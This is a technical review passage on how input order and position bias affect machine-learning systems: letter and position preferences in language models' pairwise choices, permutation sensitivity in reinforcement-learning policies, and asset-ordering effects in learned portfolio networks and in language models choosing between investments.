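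The researchers also fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome a value and predicts which of two outcomes a language model will choose. Its predictions were much better when the researchers averaged the language model's answers over both orders, so that always answering "A" counted as a 50–50 split between the two outcomes. They call this strong evidence that language models have learned to indicate neutrality by always choosing the same letter.

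The evidence is consistent with a letter preference that expresses nothing. Averaging over both orders cancels a letter preference whatever its origin, so it should improve the predictions either way. A small lean towards A would also produce exactly the answers GPT-4o gave about the car if the two options were otherwise nearly tied.

A model that answers A in both orders may still slightly prefer the car to $3,000, if that preference is weaker than its lean towards A. One way to check would be to raise the sum in small steps. A chooser who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car should prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, exact indifference at $3,000 would be a poor description of its preferences. It might have a weak preference that the lean hides, or no settled way of comparing money with cars.

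*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) treats indifference and inner conflict as separate states and simulates what happens when people in either state have to choose. Their forced choices can distort an estimate of what they value, but not if they decide by a fair coin flip. Unlike a coin flip, a model that always answers A picks the same outcome every time if the researcher uses only one order. With both orders, it picks each outcome once, which has the same effect on average as a coin flip. Mazeika and colleagues were therefore right to average over both orders, even if their explanation of why the model prefers a letter is wrong.

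A more direct test would offer the model a "no preference" answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does this for moral dilemmas by adding the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to the two possible actions. If a model answers A in both orders because it is indifferent, it should switch to "Equal" on those pairs and keep its choice on the others. The test would also have to vary the position of "Equal", since a model could choose or avoid that answer because of its position.

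Indifference between the options could explain a preference for a position or letter only in models that drop the preference when one option is clearly better, as GPT-4o did at $10,000. The five small models in Kireyev's hotel test chose the first hotel almost regardless of price or rating, so we can't tell from this whether they rate the two hotels equally.

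## Why does the order of inputs matter to a reinforcement-learning policy?

An ordinary network has separate weights for each input slot, so a driving policy may brake differently when two surrounding cars swap slots, even though nothing on the road has changed. Networks that process every car with the same weights can avoid this. Several studies show that ordinary policies fail when their inputs are reordered, but there is very little evidence on whether policies favour whatever is in a particular slot.

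### Each weight belongs to a slot

Suppose a driving policy receives one number for each of two nearby cars, a closeness that runs from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching), and computes how hard to brake:

braking = 0.8 × slot 1 + 0.2 × slot 2

A red car has a closeness of 0.9 and a blue car 0.1. With the red car in slot 1 and the blue car in slot 2, the policy's braking output is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the slots swapped, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The policy brakes almost three times as hard in the first case, even though the two cars are in the same places in both.

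Swapping inputs x₁ and x₂, which have weights w₁ and w₂, changes the output by (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂). The change is zero only if the weights are equal or the two cars are equally close. A larger network computes many weighted sums and passes them through further layers, and it can learn to give the same answer in both orders.

Unequal weights on the input slots are sometimes right. If slot 1 always holds the car ahead and slot 2 the car behind, the slot carries information that the policy should use. But if the software fills the slots in whatever order it detected the cars, a car's slot doesn't indicate how dangerous the car is, and a policy that depends on the slot has an ordering artifact.

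A policy can ignore the order of interchangeable objects without losing any reward. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, proved this for tasks such as pushing several cubes to their targets, where neither the reward nor the physics depends on the order in which the cubes and their targets are listed. The proof starts by giving every situation a value of zero, whatever the order. Each update then adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. Neither part depends on the order, so the updated values don't either, and repeated updates converge to the true values. Zhou and colleagues conclude that every optimal policy ignores order, but a policy that uses order to choose between two exactly equally good actions is also optimal.

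### Many descriptions of one scene

N interchangeable objects can be listed in N! orders, so an ordinary network may have to learn the same response many times. Mern, Sadigh and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Exchangeable Input Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much ignoring order shrinks the input space. Three objects in ten possible places, with at most one object per place, give 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered lists but only 120 different scenes, because each scene can be listed in 3! = 6 ways. With five objects, each scene could be listed in 5! = 120 ways.

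One experiment used a simulated agent that had to reach any one of several pieces of food. Each piece kept the same slot in the input throughout training, but its place in the world was random, so no slot was better than another. A standard learning algorithm using an ordinary network failed to solve the task within 1,000 rounds of training when there were more than two pieces. The same algorithm solved it with up to five pieces when the network ignored their order. In a harder task, defending a convoy from attackers, the ordinary network learned nothing useful in 20 million time steps, while the network that ignored order came close to the best possible performance in 6 million.

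Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference with a simulated robot arm. An ordinary network could learn to push one cube but not three, while two kinds of order-ignoring network learned both tasks. The difference remained when the networks learned by imitating successful examples. After 5,000 demonstrations with three cubes, the ordinary network almost never succeeded, while the best order-ignoring network almost always did.

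These gains don't mean that an ordinary network needs N! times as much data, because networks generalise to some extent from one order to another. Duan and colleagues trained networks on a million random scenes with up to 20 cars each. Twenty cars can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, yet the networks that received the cars unsorted still learned something. Sorting the cars, which leaves one order per scene, reduced the error by only 20.7% on average.

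### Permutation sensitivity in driving

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, studied driving through intersections without traffic lights. They call a policy permutation sensitive, as opposed to permutation invariant, if at least two orders of the same surrounding cars give different action probabilities. The definition doesn't measure how often or how much the action changes, so a tiny change in steering counts as much as a swerve.

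Leng and colleagues replaced an ordinary network with one based on attention, which combines information from all the cars regardless of their order. The average collision rate in simulation across left turns, right turns and driving straight fell from 15.2% to 4.3%. The largest drop was in left turns, from 20.4% to 4.8%. Adding a separate safety mechanism reduced the average to 1.6%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from ignoring order. Attention also lets a network give more weight to the cars that matter most, and the study includes no network that ignores order without using attention. The study also does not report what happens when the same cars appear in a different order, which would measure permutation sensitivity directly.

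### Why sorting is not a complete cure

Engineers often sort the cars by a fixed rule, such as nearest first. If the rule also settles ties, every order of the same cars becomes the same input, so the policy is permutation invariant. However, sorting causes problems when the cars move.

The following example adapts one from Duan and colleagues. Two cars are approaching, car A at 2 metres per second and car B at 5. The policy lists the nearest car first and computes

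braking = 0.10 × speed of nearest car + 0.04 × speed of other car

Braking is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 while A is slightly nearer, but jumps to 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 when B becomes slightly nearer. A movement of one centimetre can cause this jump, although it barely changes the situation. If the two cars stay almost level, their ranks could swap repeatedly, and the braking would jump each time.

A policy that also used the distances would have the same problem, because both distances are equal at the moment of the swap and only the speeds switch positions. A network can learn to produce the same output just before and just after the swap, but it has to learn this from data for every pair of neighbouring ranks. Duan and colleagues also point out that a sensible sorting rule is hard to find at an intersection, where a distant car on a crossing path may matter more than a near one driving away.

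Even a network that ignores order can have a related jump, because many driving programs pass on only a limited number of the closest cars. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) sets a generous limit of 32. With a limit of four, a fast car that was fifth closest would be missing from the input until it came closer than the fourth, and would then replace it all at once.

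### One shared function, then a sum

The usual remedy has three steps, known as the Deep Sets form after the 2017 paper that introduced it:

f(x₁, …, x_N) = ρ( φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_N) )

A small network φ first turns each car's data into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every car. The program then adds up these lists, and the total is the same whichever slot each car was in. A second network, ρ, turns the total into an action. Data on the agent's own car and the road can go straight to ρ, in their usual slots, because they are not interchangeable.

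The function φ is necessary because adding up the raw data would lose too much. Closeness values of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but the first scene is much more dangerous. Suppose φ instead returns both the closeness and its square:

| Closeness of the two cars | Sum of closeness | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

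The first two rows match, as they should, and the third is different. ρ can recover the closeness of the nearer car without using the slots, as (s + √(2q − s²)) / 2, where s is the sum and q is the sum of squares. This gives 0.9 for the first two rows and 0.5 for the third.

Duan and colleagues use higher powers in the same way to argue that a sum can preserve everything about a scene. According to their theorem, φ needs one more output than the total number of numbers describing the cars, so 101 outputs are enough for up to 20 cars with five numbers each. But the proof has a gap, because it sums the powers of each number separately. This preserves the set of distances and the set of speeds, but not which speed belongs to which distance. A near, fast car and a distant, slow one give the same sums as a near, slow car and a distant, fast one. Products such as closeness times speed would distinguish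 these scenes, and a trained φ can learn them, so the method may work well even though the proof fails.

In their experiments, the shared function and sum reduced the error by 62.2% compared with sorted cars and 67.5% compared with unsorted ones. However, the experiments tested how well the networks reproduced six invented formulas from random data, not how well they drove. The formulas computed something for each car and then took the minimum, maximum or mean, which is close to the structure of the proposed network. Sorting by distance on real roads could also work better than the sorting tested here, which used a random number with no special importance in the formulas.

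Averaging the cars' features instead of adding them also ignores order, but it loses the number of cars unless the program supplies it separately. One of Li and Czarnecki's networks estimates how safe each action is with respect to each car and takes the minimum across cars, so the most threatening car determines the result. This network had a collision rate of 3.6%, compared with 10.9% for one that added up the cars' features. It also learned from separate rewards for each car, which may explain part of the difference. Both networks ignored order, so the comparison doesn't show whether ignoring order helps.

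Attention computes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the cars' data, not on their slots. Leng and colleagues prefer attention to a plain sum because a plain sum counts every car equally, which makes it hard to pick out the relevant ones. However, φ can reduce this problem by learning to return values close to zero for irrelevant cars. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the plain sum usually learned faster than attention, but attention did better on the difficult three-cube task, perhaps because it represents relations between objects more directly.

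### Shuffling the sensors

The best-known demonstrations of how reordering inputs affects a policy are from 2021 and 2022. They are now mainly of historical interest because they used small networks and simple simulated tasks, but they tested reordering directly.

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, trained an ordinary network to swing up a pole attached to a cart and keep it balanced. During training, the network received five readings, including the cart's position and speed, always in the same order. Across 1,000 test runs, it averaged 593 with the readings in that order and 38 when the researchers shuffled them. On a simulated four-legged robot with 28 readings, an ordinary network's score fell from 2,700 to 232.

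Their own design gives each reading to a copy of the same small network, which stores information from earlier readings and also receives the agent's last action. Each copy returns a message, and an attention layer combines the messages into a fixed number of weighted sums. An ordinary network then uses these sums to choose the action. Although this agent trained with the readings in only one order, it scored 472 on the cart task in that order and 471 after a shuffle. On the four-legged robot, it scored 2,576 with shuffled readings.

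The agent needs time to work out which input is which. Tang and Ha tested this by reshuffling the inputs while the agent was acting, and the table shows its average scores.

| Reshuffled every | Cart and pole | Four-legged robot | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

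Researchers cut the screens of Pong and a car-racing game into small squares and shuffled them. Frequent reshuffling hardly affected the racing agent, but it made the Pong agent lose nearly every point. An agent that ignores input order can therefore still perform badly when the order keeps changing, because it may have to identify its inputs again after each change.

In *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, Pedersen and Risi (2022) reduced the requirement to a simple rule that training must not tie any weight to a particular input slot. Their network passes each reading through a copy of the same unit, averages the results and chooses an action from the average. They compared it with an ordinary recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. They trained both networks with the inputs in a fixed order and ran 1,000 test episodes per condition. Scores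 can be negative, and higher is better.

| Task | Shared units, new order each episode | Shared units, new order every 5 steps | Ordinary network, new order each episode | Ordinary network, new order every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 485.2 | 481.8 | 172.8 | 23.1 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −108.9 | −104.5 | −396.3 | −280.1 |
| Driving up a hill | −99.5 | −107.5 | −149.4 | −193.3 |

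The ordinary network's score of −149.4 on the hill task understates the damage. This task has only two inputs, so a random order is the training order half the time. Training stopped only once the network averaged at least −105 in that order. If it did equally well in the test episodes that used the training order, it must have averaged about −194 or worse in the others, close to the lowest possible score of −200.

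The results on the pole task are less impressive than they look, because a version of Pedersen and Risi's network without any memory still scored 496 out of 500 when they reshuffled the inputs every five steps. This version receives four unlabelled numbers at each step and cannot use earlier readings to identify which one is the pole's angle. The task must therefore be solvable without identifying the readings, at least most of the time. It is easier than Tang and Ha's task because the pole starts upright.

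### When the slot identifies the sensor

Unlike the cars in the driving case, a cart's position and a pole's angle are not interchangeable, and an ordinary network can distinguish them only by their slots. Shuffling the inputs without notice makes the network fail because the slots it reasonably relied on no longer identify them correctly. Its drop from 593 to 38 shows how strongly its weights depend on the slots, but this is more a case of miswired inputs than an ordering artifact.

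*Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* (2026) similarly distinguishes renumbering a wireless transmitter's antennas from moving signals between them. Renumbering leaves the physical situation unchanged, so the best achievable performance stays the same. Moving the signals to other antennas preserves that performance only if the antennas are alike in the relevant respects.

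Removing the slots therefore has a drawback whenever the slots identify something. Tang and Ha's agent scored 472 on the cart task, 121 points less than the ordinary network in its usual order, and they attribute this to the time it needs to identify its inputs. But one reshuffle halfway through an episode lowered the agent's score by 65 points, so identifying the inputs once at the start might explain only about half of the gap. Identification can be especially hard on a legged robot because many joints have the same range and move in similar ways. The small networks therefore also receive the last action, which lets them learn which joint responds to which command.

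A designer who knows what each reading is can avoid this problem by attaching that identity to the reading. Zhou and colleagues add a marker to each object's data that distinguishes cubes from switches. Mern and colleagues compute separate sums for food and poison and keep them in fixed slots. Both methods keep the useful distinction while ignoring the order of objects of the same kind. The marker has to move with the object, because a marker that belongs to the slot makes the network depend on order again.

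Other drawbacks are practical. Pedersen and Risi's version without memory often failed to learn within 5,000 rounds of training, while the ordinary recurrent network needed only hundreds. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025), which builds on this line of work, lists the computation needed for attention over many inputs as a major limitation and proposes a more expressive form of attention to speed up learning.

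A policy that ignores the order of its inputs can still depend on the order of its outputs. Tang and Ha's agent can cope with shuffled sensors but not with shuffled motors. Pedersen and Risi extended their network to handle both, and it did well when the order stayed fixed during an episode but worse the more often they shuffled it. After each shuffle of the outputs, the agent has to try actions to find out what they do.

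### Newer systems

Reinforcement learning has since moved towards transformers. Attention without position information treats its inputs as a set, so transformers suit teams of robots or lists of objects. The review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes independence from agent order as a foundation for policies that can adapt to new teams.

A transformer's output can still depend on the order of its inputs if the designer adds information about the slots. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) studied a transformer that controls three simulated agents, which have to spread out over three landmarks. For each agent, the network adds up three vectors: one computed from what the agent observes, one for its identity number and one for its place in the sequence. When the agents changed places in the tests, the identity and place vectors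 stayed with the slots.

The policy here should be equivariant, meaning that each agent keeps its own action when the order of the agents changes. The researchers fed the agents into the network in random orders and compared each agent's action with its action in the usual order. They found that 49.8% of the actions differed. The researchers always took the most probable action, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

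With a training penalty for giving different outputs in different input orders, the share of changed actions fell to 19.6%, but all three agents chose the same action 73.9% of the time, up from 18.7%. A policy that gives every agent the same action passes any reordering test, whether or not it coordinates them well. With four agents, the same penalty produced identical actions at every step, and reordering changed none of them. That policy also had the highest score of the six trained for four agents, but each was trained only once, and scores varied widely between runs in the three-agent experiment. A test of order dependence should therefore also check that the agents still act differently when they need to.

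Ignoring order doesn't always improve performance. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari games, using lists of the objects on the screen and their positions. On a scale where 1 is roughly human level, an ordinary network scored 0.62 and an order-ignoring transformer scored 0.54. When positions were given relative to the player's character instead of the screen, the ordinary network's score rose to 0.77 and the transformer's to 1.10. How the input described positions mattered more than the order of the list, at least when the order was the same in testing as in training.

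### Failing in a new order is not favouring a slot

A policy can do badly when its inputs change places even if it doesn't react more strongly to one slot overall. The braking policy at the start of this section reacts four times as strongly to whatever is in slot 1. But another policy might react more strongly to slot 1 in heavy traffic and to slot 2 in light traffic. Swapping two cars would change its braking as often as it changes the first policy's, though neither slot would have more influence overall.

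Language-model researchers separate these effects by measuring how often an answer flips and what it flips to. The studies of policies measure only something like the flip rate. Tang and Ha report how far the score falls, as do Pedersen and Risi, but this doesn't show which slot the policy relied on. Thakur and Singhal come closest to measuring both, because they compare individual actions, and they describe the policy as attaching behaviour to slots. But they don't report whether agents in one slot are more likely to get a certain action or landmark.

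There is good evidence that ordinary policies can fail when their inputs come in an unfamiliar order, but these studies offer almost none that policies systematically favour one of several interchangeable items because of its slot. The food-gathering task of Mern and colleagues could be used to test for such a preference. Their ordinary network learned the version with two pieces of food, so a researcher could place the pieces at nearly equal distances, swap their slots and count how often the agent goes to the one in slot 1. Training would have to put the nearer piece in each slot equally often, as in their experiment. Otherwise, a preference for slot 1 could mean that the agent had learned where the nearer food usually appears.

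## Does the numbering of assets affect a learned portfolio?

The numbering of assets can affect how well a learned portfolio performs. In a 2021 experiment, the annual return of one trading network varied about as much with the order of the stocks as with its random starting weights. A network designed to avoid the problem was much less affected. Language models that choose between two investments can also favour the one listed first, but few studies have measured this.

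### What the network has to do

A portfolio network receives the recent prices of a fixed set of assets and outputs the percentage of the money to put into each. *WaveCorr* (Marzban, Delage and colleagues, 2021) studied this task with 50 Canadian stocks. Each day, the network receives a table with one row per stock, covering the last 32 days, and outputs 50 percentages that add up to 100%. Training adjusts the network to raise the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The researchers trained their networks on prices from 2003 to 2009, chose settings using 2010 to 2013, and tested the networks on 2014 to 2019.

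The order of the days matters because a price rise followed by a fall is different from a fall followed by a rise, but the order of the stocks usually doesn't matter. If the stocks are listed alphabetically, for example, a company that changed its name could move to another row without becoming a better or worse investment.

### Neighbours in the list

Many networks process price histories with a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position along an axis. This makes sense along the time axis, because "one day earlier" means the same thing on a Tuesday as on a Friday. CS-PPN, a network that Yifan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, also applies a convolution across the assets, even though their order is arbitrary.

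Marzban and colleagues write out the calculation for five assets. The names here are invented, and each cell shows the weight that multiplies an asset's history.

| Result for | Gold | Silver | Oil | Wheat | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | none | none |
| Silver | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | none |
| Oil | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
| Wheat | none | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
| Copper | none | none | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |

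The weight w₄ always applies to the next asset in the list. Suppose that a rise in silver tends to come before a rise in gold. Training can use this by increasing w₄, but the same weight then makes silver respond to oil, oil to wheat and wheat to copper. If silver and copper trade places, silver is then too far down the list to contribute to gold's result. A longer set of weights would cover every asset, but unrelated pairs would still share a weight.

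The assets at the ends of the list also have fewer neighbours. Suppose all five assets have the same recent history, which counts as 1, and all five weights are 1. The results are then 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3. If the network turned these directly into shares with a softmax, the usual formula for this step, the assets would get 7%, 18%, 50%, 18% and 7% of the money. Oil would get half only because it is in the middle of the list. If the assets' later returns were independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of this portfolio's return would be 27% higher than that of an even split.

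A full network has more layers, and training could correct for this. Marzban and colleagues compared returns, not the portfolio share given to each slot, so their experiment doesn't show whether CS-PPN allocates more to the middle of the list.

Their own network, WaveCorr, replaces the sliding step with this one:

result for asset i = w₀xᵢ + (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅) + b

Here xᵢ is the asset's own history, w₀ is a weight that all assets share, and b is a constant. The sum in brackets covers every asset and is the same in every row. In the example with identical histories, each asset would get 20%.

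### How much the order mattered

To measure the effect of numbering, Marzban and colleagues trained both networks repeatedly, each time with the 50 stocks in a new random order. In other experiments, they changed the random seed instead, which gave the networks new starting weights. The table shows the average annual return in the test period and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points. None of these runs included trading costs.

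| What changed between runs | CS-PPN | WaveCorr |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the stocks | 35% ± 5 | 48% ± 1 |
| Starting weights, trading-cost experiment | 35% ± 4 | 42% ± 3 |
| Starting weights, portfolio-size experiment | 32% ± 4 | 43% ± 5 |

For CS-PPN, numbering mattered about as much as the seed. Engineers often train a network several times because they know the seed matters, but they might never think to change the order of the stocks. The difference in money is also large. Over five years, a return of 30% a year multiplies an investment by 3.7, while 40% a year multiplies it by 5.4.

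WaveCorr's return varied a fifth as much as CS-PPN's when the order of the assets changed. Its advantage was smaller on the Sharpe ratio, which both networks were trained to maximise. The standard deviation of that ratio was 0.19 for WaveCorr and 0.37 for CS-PPN.

Marzban and colleagues attribute the greater stability entirely to the new layer. But the two networks differ in other ways, since CS-PPN combines two sub-networks and WaveCorr has only one. Replacing only the sliding layer in CS-PPN would have better isolated the new layer's effect.

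The number of runs is also small. The experiments on starting weights used about ten runs per condition, and the paper doesn't report how many it used for the reorderings. If it used ten there too, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 3.4 to 9.1 points where CS-PPN's figure is 5, and from 2.8 to 7.3 where it is 4. So numbering could easily matter somewhat less than the seed, or considerably more. The gap between 5 points and 1 is harder to attribute to chance.

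The returns are unrealistically high. The researchers drew their stocks from 70 companies that stayed in the main Canadian index for the whole period, which leaves out any that failed or shrank. A commission of just 0.05% cut WaveCorr's return from 42% to 27%. The test also covers only one market and two networks that are now at least five years old. It shows that numbering can affect a portfolio network, but not how much it affects the networks funds use today.

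### Two meanings of invariance

WaveCorr satisfies what Marzban and colleagues call asset permutation invariance, but reordering the inputs of a trained WaveCorr can still change its portfolio. This is because their definition applies to the whole set of functions the network could learn, not to the particular function it did learn.

Let f be a function that turns price histories into shares, and let σ be a reordering of the assets. One can reorder the histories, apply f, and put the resulting shares back in the original order, which is written σ⁻¹f(σx). The stricter, function-level property is that this makes no difference:

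σ⁻¹f(σx) = f(x)

This is the same as permutation equivariance, where each asset keeps its share when the order changes. The set-level property is weaker, requiring only that if the network can represent f with some weights, it can also represent σ⁻¹f(σx) with some other weights.

WaveCorr has the set-level property because its weights can move with the assets. If silver moves from slot 2 to slot 5, the network can compute the same portfolio as before once silver's weight is moved from w₂ to w₅. This doesn't work for CS-PPN, because w₂ has several uses in the table above and weighting silver is only one of them. An ordinary network that connects every input to every unit also has the set-level property, so the property is not hard to satisfy.

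The set-level property covers renumbering before training but not after it. When the starting weights are random, renumbering the assets before training WaveCorr is equivalent to redrawing some of those weights, so it adds no randomness beyond what the seed already provides. But if a data supplier reorders the columns after training, silver's weight will apply to some other asset. Tang and Ha shuffled their agents' sensors after training, so their experiment tested function-level invariance, which the WaveCorr experiment did not.

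The function-level property also has a drawback. If an oil company and an airline swap price histories, the network has to swap their portfolio weights, regardless of its training data. It therefore can't learn facts about the airline that recent prices don't reveal, such as its tendency to do well after oil falls. It can only learn rules like "buy assets whose histories look like this when others look like that".

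Marzban and colleagues repeat an earlier claim that such networks cannot model correlations. The claim seems too strong, since a network could compute correlations from the 32 days of prices it receives. But it could not store a relationship that appears over years of training data and is hard to detect in those 32 days.

WaveCorr only partly fixes this. Its weights let it learn that oil's history is a useful signal for the whole portfolio. But the bracketed sum is the same for every asset, and the other layers treat every row alike, so two stocks with the same price history and the same current holdings will always get the same share, even if one was consistently better in the training data.

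A network that ignores the order of assets can still earn poor returns. EIIE, a network from 2017, processes each asset separately with the same weights, so the numbering of assets cannot affect its choices. With a commission of 0.05%, it lost 1% a year on the Canadian stocks, where CS-PPN gained 21% and WaveCorr 27%. On 50 American stocks, EIIE gained 16%, CS-PPN 14% and WaveCorr 19%. Splitting the money evenly among the American stocks, which requires no learning, gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.18, about the same as WaveCorr's 1.17.

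### An identity that moves with the asset

A network can store facts about each asset without being affected by the numbering if each asset carries a marker, as the cubes and switches did in Zhou and colleagues' tasks. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *DeePM*, use this method in a system that trades 50 futures and currency contracts. They criticise networks that stack the features of all assets into one input, partly because the order of the assets is arbitrary and such networks don't account for this.

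DeePM adds a learned vector to each asset's data, then combines information across assets with attention, which ignores the order of its inputs. Gold gets the same vector whichever row it is in, so reordering the rows doesn't change any asset's result.

A simplified example uses one number for each vector. Based on their recent prices, gold gets a score of 0.2 and oil gets 0.4. During training, gold was in slot 1 and oil in slot 2, and the network learned to add 0.3 to gold's score and subtract 0.1 from oil's.

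| Order | Learned number belongs to | Gold's score | Oil's score | Gold's share | Oil's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, oil | asset | 0.5 | 0.3 | 55% | 45% |
| Oil, gold | asset | 0.5 | 0.3 | 55% | 45% |
| Gold, oil | slot | 0.5 | 0.3 | 55% | 45% |
| Oil, gold | slot | 0.1 | 0.7 | 35% | 65% |

DeePM also uses a fixed map of economic links, such as those between interest rates and currencies. Anyone who renumbers the assets has to renumber this map in the same way, or the links will connect the wrong assets.

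In tests on past data from 2010 to 2025, DeePM's risk-adjusted returns after costs were about twice those of classical trend-following strategies. This doesn't show how much the treatment of order contributed. Wood and colleagues attribute most of the performance to other features, including the map, the handling of trading costs and a one-day delay in the data that assets share.

A learned identity can also create unwarranted differences between assets. Two funds that track the same index are interchangeable, but if each has its own vector, chance differences in the starting values or the training data could lead the network to allocate more to one than the other. As with the names on résumés, reordering the inputs would not reveal this difference.

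### When the choices really are interchangeable

Training can settle on one of two equally good choices by chance, even when numbering plays no part. Teichmann and Wutte (2023) found an example in *Machine Learning-powered Pricing of the Multidimensional Passport Option*. A passport option lets its holder trade for a fixed period and keep any profit without paying for a loss. In their version, the holder can go long, which earns money when the price rises, or short, which earns money when it falls, by at most one unit in total. To price the option, the seller has to find the holder's best strategy.

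Since the holder doesn't pay for losses, larger swings are better, and the best position is always one of the extremes. With a single asset, the best strategy is to go short when the account is in profit and long when it is in loss. When the account is at zero, going short and going long are equally good.

Teichmann and Wutte first trained networks directly, using a separate network for each of 32 trading steps. Each network could output any position from −1 (fully short) to 1 (fully long). After training, each network always output the same extreme, whichever it had been closer to before training. The average payoff was indistinguishable from that of choosing at random.

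Suppose that, in a single step, the account starts at zero and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.2. The paper proves that maximising the expected profit is equivalent to maximising the expected absolute value of the final balance, which is 0.2 × |q| for a position q. Training therefore moves a network that starts at 0.1 up to 1, and one that starts at −0.1 down to −1. It never switches a network from one extreme to the other, because the network would have to pass through zero, where the expected absolute value is lowest. The network therefore stays at its extreme even when the account moves and the other extreme becomes better.

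The solution was to have the network output a probability for each extreme position. Suppose going long is worth 0.20 and going short 0.22. If p is the probability of going long, the expected value is 0.22 − 0.02p. Lowering p raises this value wherever training starts, so training can't get stuck behind a low point between the two positions. Two training methods based on this idea both found the best strategy for one asset.

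The researchers then tried both methods on two assets with the same starting price and volatility, whose prices moved independently. The payoffs were statistically as good as the best possible, and the networks appeared to use the two assets about equally.

These results are not a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. Direct training failed to treat long and short positions evenly with one asset, while the new methods treated two assets evenly. Teichmann and Wutte don't report what direct training would do with two identical assets. They judged evenness from plots. Their training also included a term that rewards spreading probability over several actions, which could itself make the treatment more even.

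The two assets were also identical only at the start. According to the researchers' formula, when two assets are equally volatile, the best choice is the one with the higher current price, because its price moves by a larger amount. The two choices tie only when the prices are equal. Each asset has the higher price about half of the time, so a network that follows the formula will use both equally often, as would a network that chose between them at random.

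Under direct training, the network's preference for long or short came from its starting weights, not from a slot. Averaged over many runs with different seeds, it should favour neither. But someone who trains the network once and uses it for years is left with whichever preference that run produced.

### Language models choosing investments

Few studies have tested whether language models favour an investment because of its position in a list. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) examined 164 conference papers and identified five main kinds of bias, such as look-ahead bias, where a test lets a model use information from after the date of its decision. Position bias was not among them. The summary of research on financial biases in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites only one study of how order affects choices between two investments.

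In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making* (2025), Dimino, Saxena and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The models chose the better investment in pairs drawn from 18 large US technology and media firms. The questions named a criterion, such as growth or risk, but gave no financial data, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about the firms in training.

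The table shows, in percentage points, how much more probability the models typically gave to a firm when it came first than when it came second. The last column shows this difference when the models were also instructed to act as a conservative investment adviser.

| Criterion | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 14 billion, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial health | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
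| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 | −48.8 |
| General attractiveness | 72.5 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two smaller models strongly favoured the first firm on all ten criteria. The largest had little overall preference on most criteria, but it favoured the first firm on risk. The typical advantage of coming first on risk fell from 28.1 points to 6.3 when the question stated the criterion before the firms.

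Dimino and colleagues conclude that the conservative instruction increases position bias on most criteria. They rely mainly on a statistic that measures how consistently the shifts point in one direction, which can be high even when the shifts are tiny. For risk, the statistic was 0.80, out of a maximum of about 0.87, although the typical shift was 0.0. The size of the shift increased substantially only for growth, where the model came to favour the second firm by 48.8 points.

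Order can still matter when the typical shift is zero. The estimate is a kind of median, and it would stay at zero even if more than a quarter of the pairs had large shifts in the same direction. These could be the pairs that are hardest for the model to separate.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, labelled A and B and described by expected return and standard deviation. The models answered with a single token. In 170 of the questions, the two portfolios were identical. On these questions, nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, put on average more than 95% of the probability on one of the two portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%.

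Six of the seven open models leaned towards the first option. That option was always labelled A, but replacing the letters with random tokens made no meaningful difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the letter. Further training nearly eliminated the preference in Llama 3.1 8B, though that model's preference was the weakest to begin with.

Buchanan and Foster's figures suggest that position can affect choices between different portfolios. This contradicts their claim that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and therefore has no economic consequence. Position decided 14% of the choices that required trading return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios that they estimated to be equally attractive to the model. It decided none of the choices when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk.

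How a model breaks an exact tie can matter if the same choice comes up repeatedly, because two funds with the same expected return and standard deviation can hold different assets. If an investor asks a model every month which of the two to buy, listing them in the same order each time, and the model always picks the first, all the money goes into one fund. If the funds' returns are independent, the standard deviation of the investor's return is then 41% higher than with an even split.

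## When must an agent break a tie, and what should break it?

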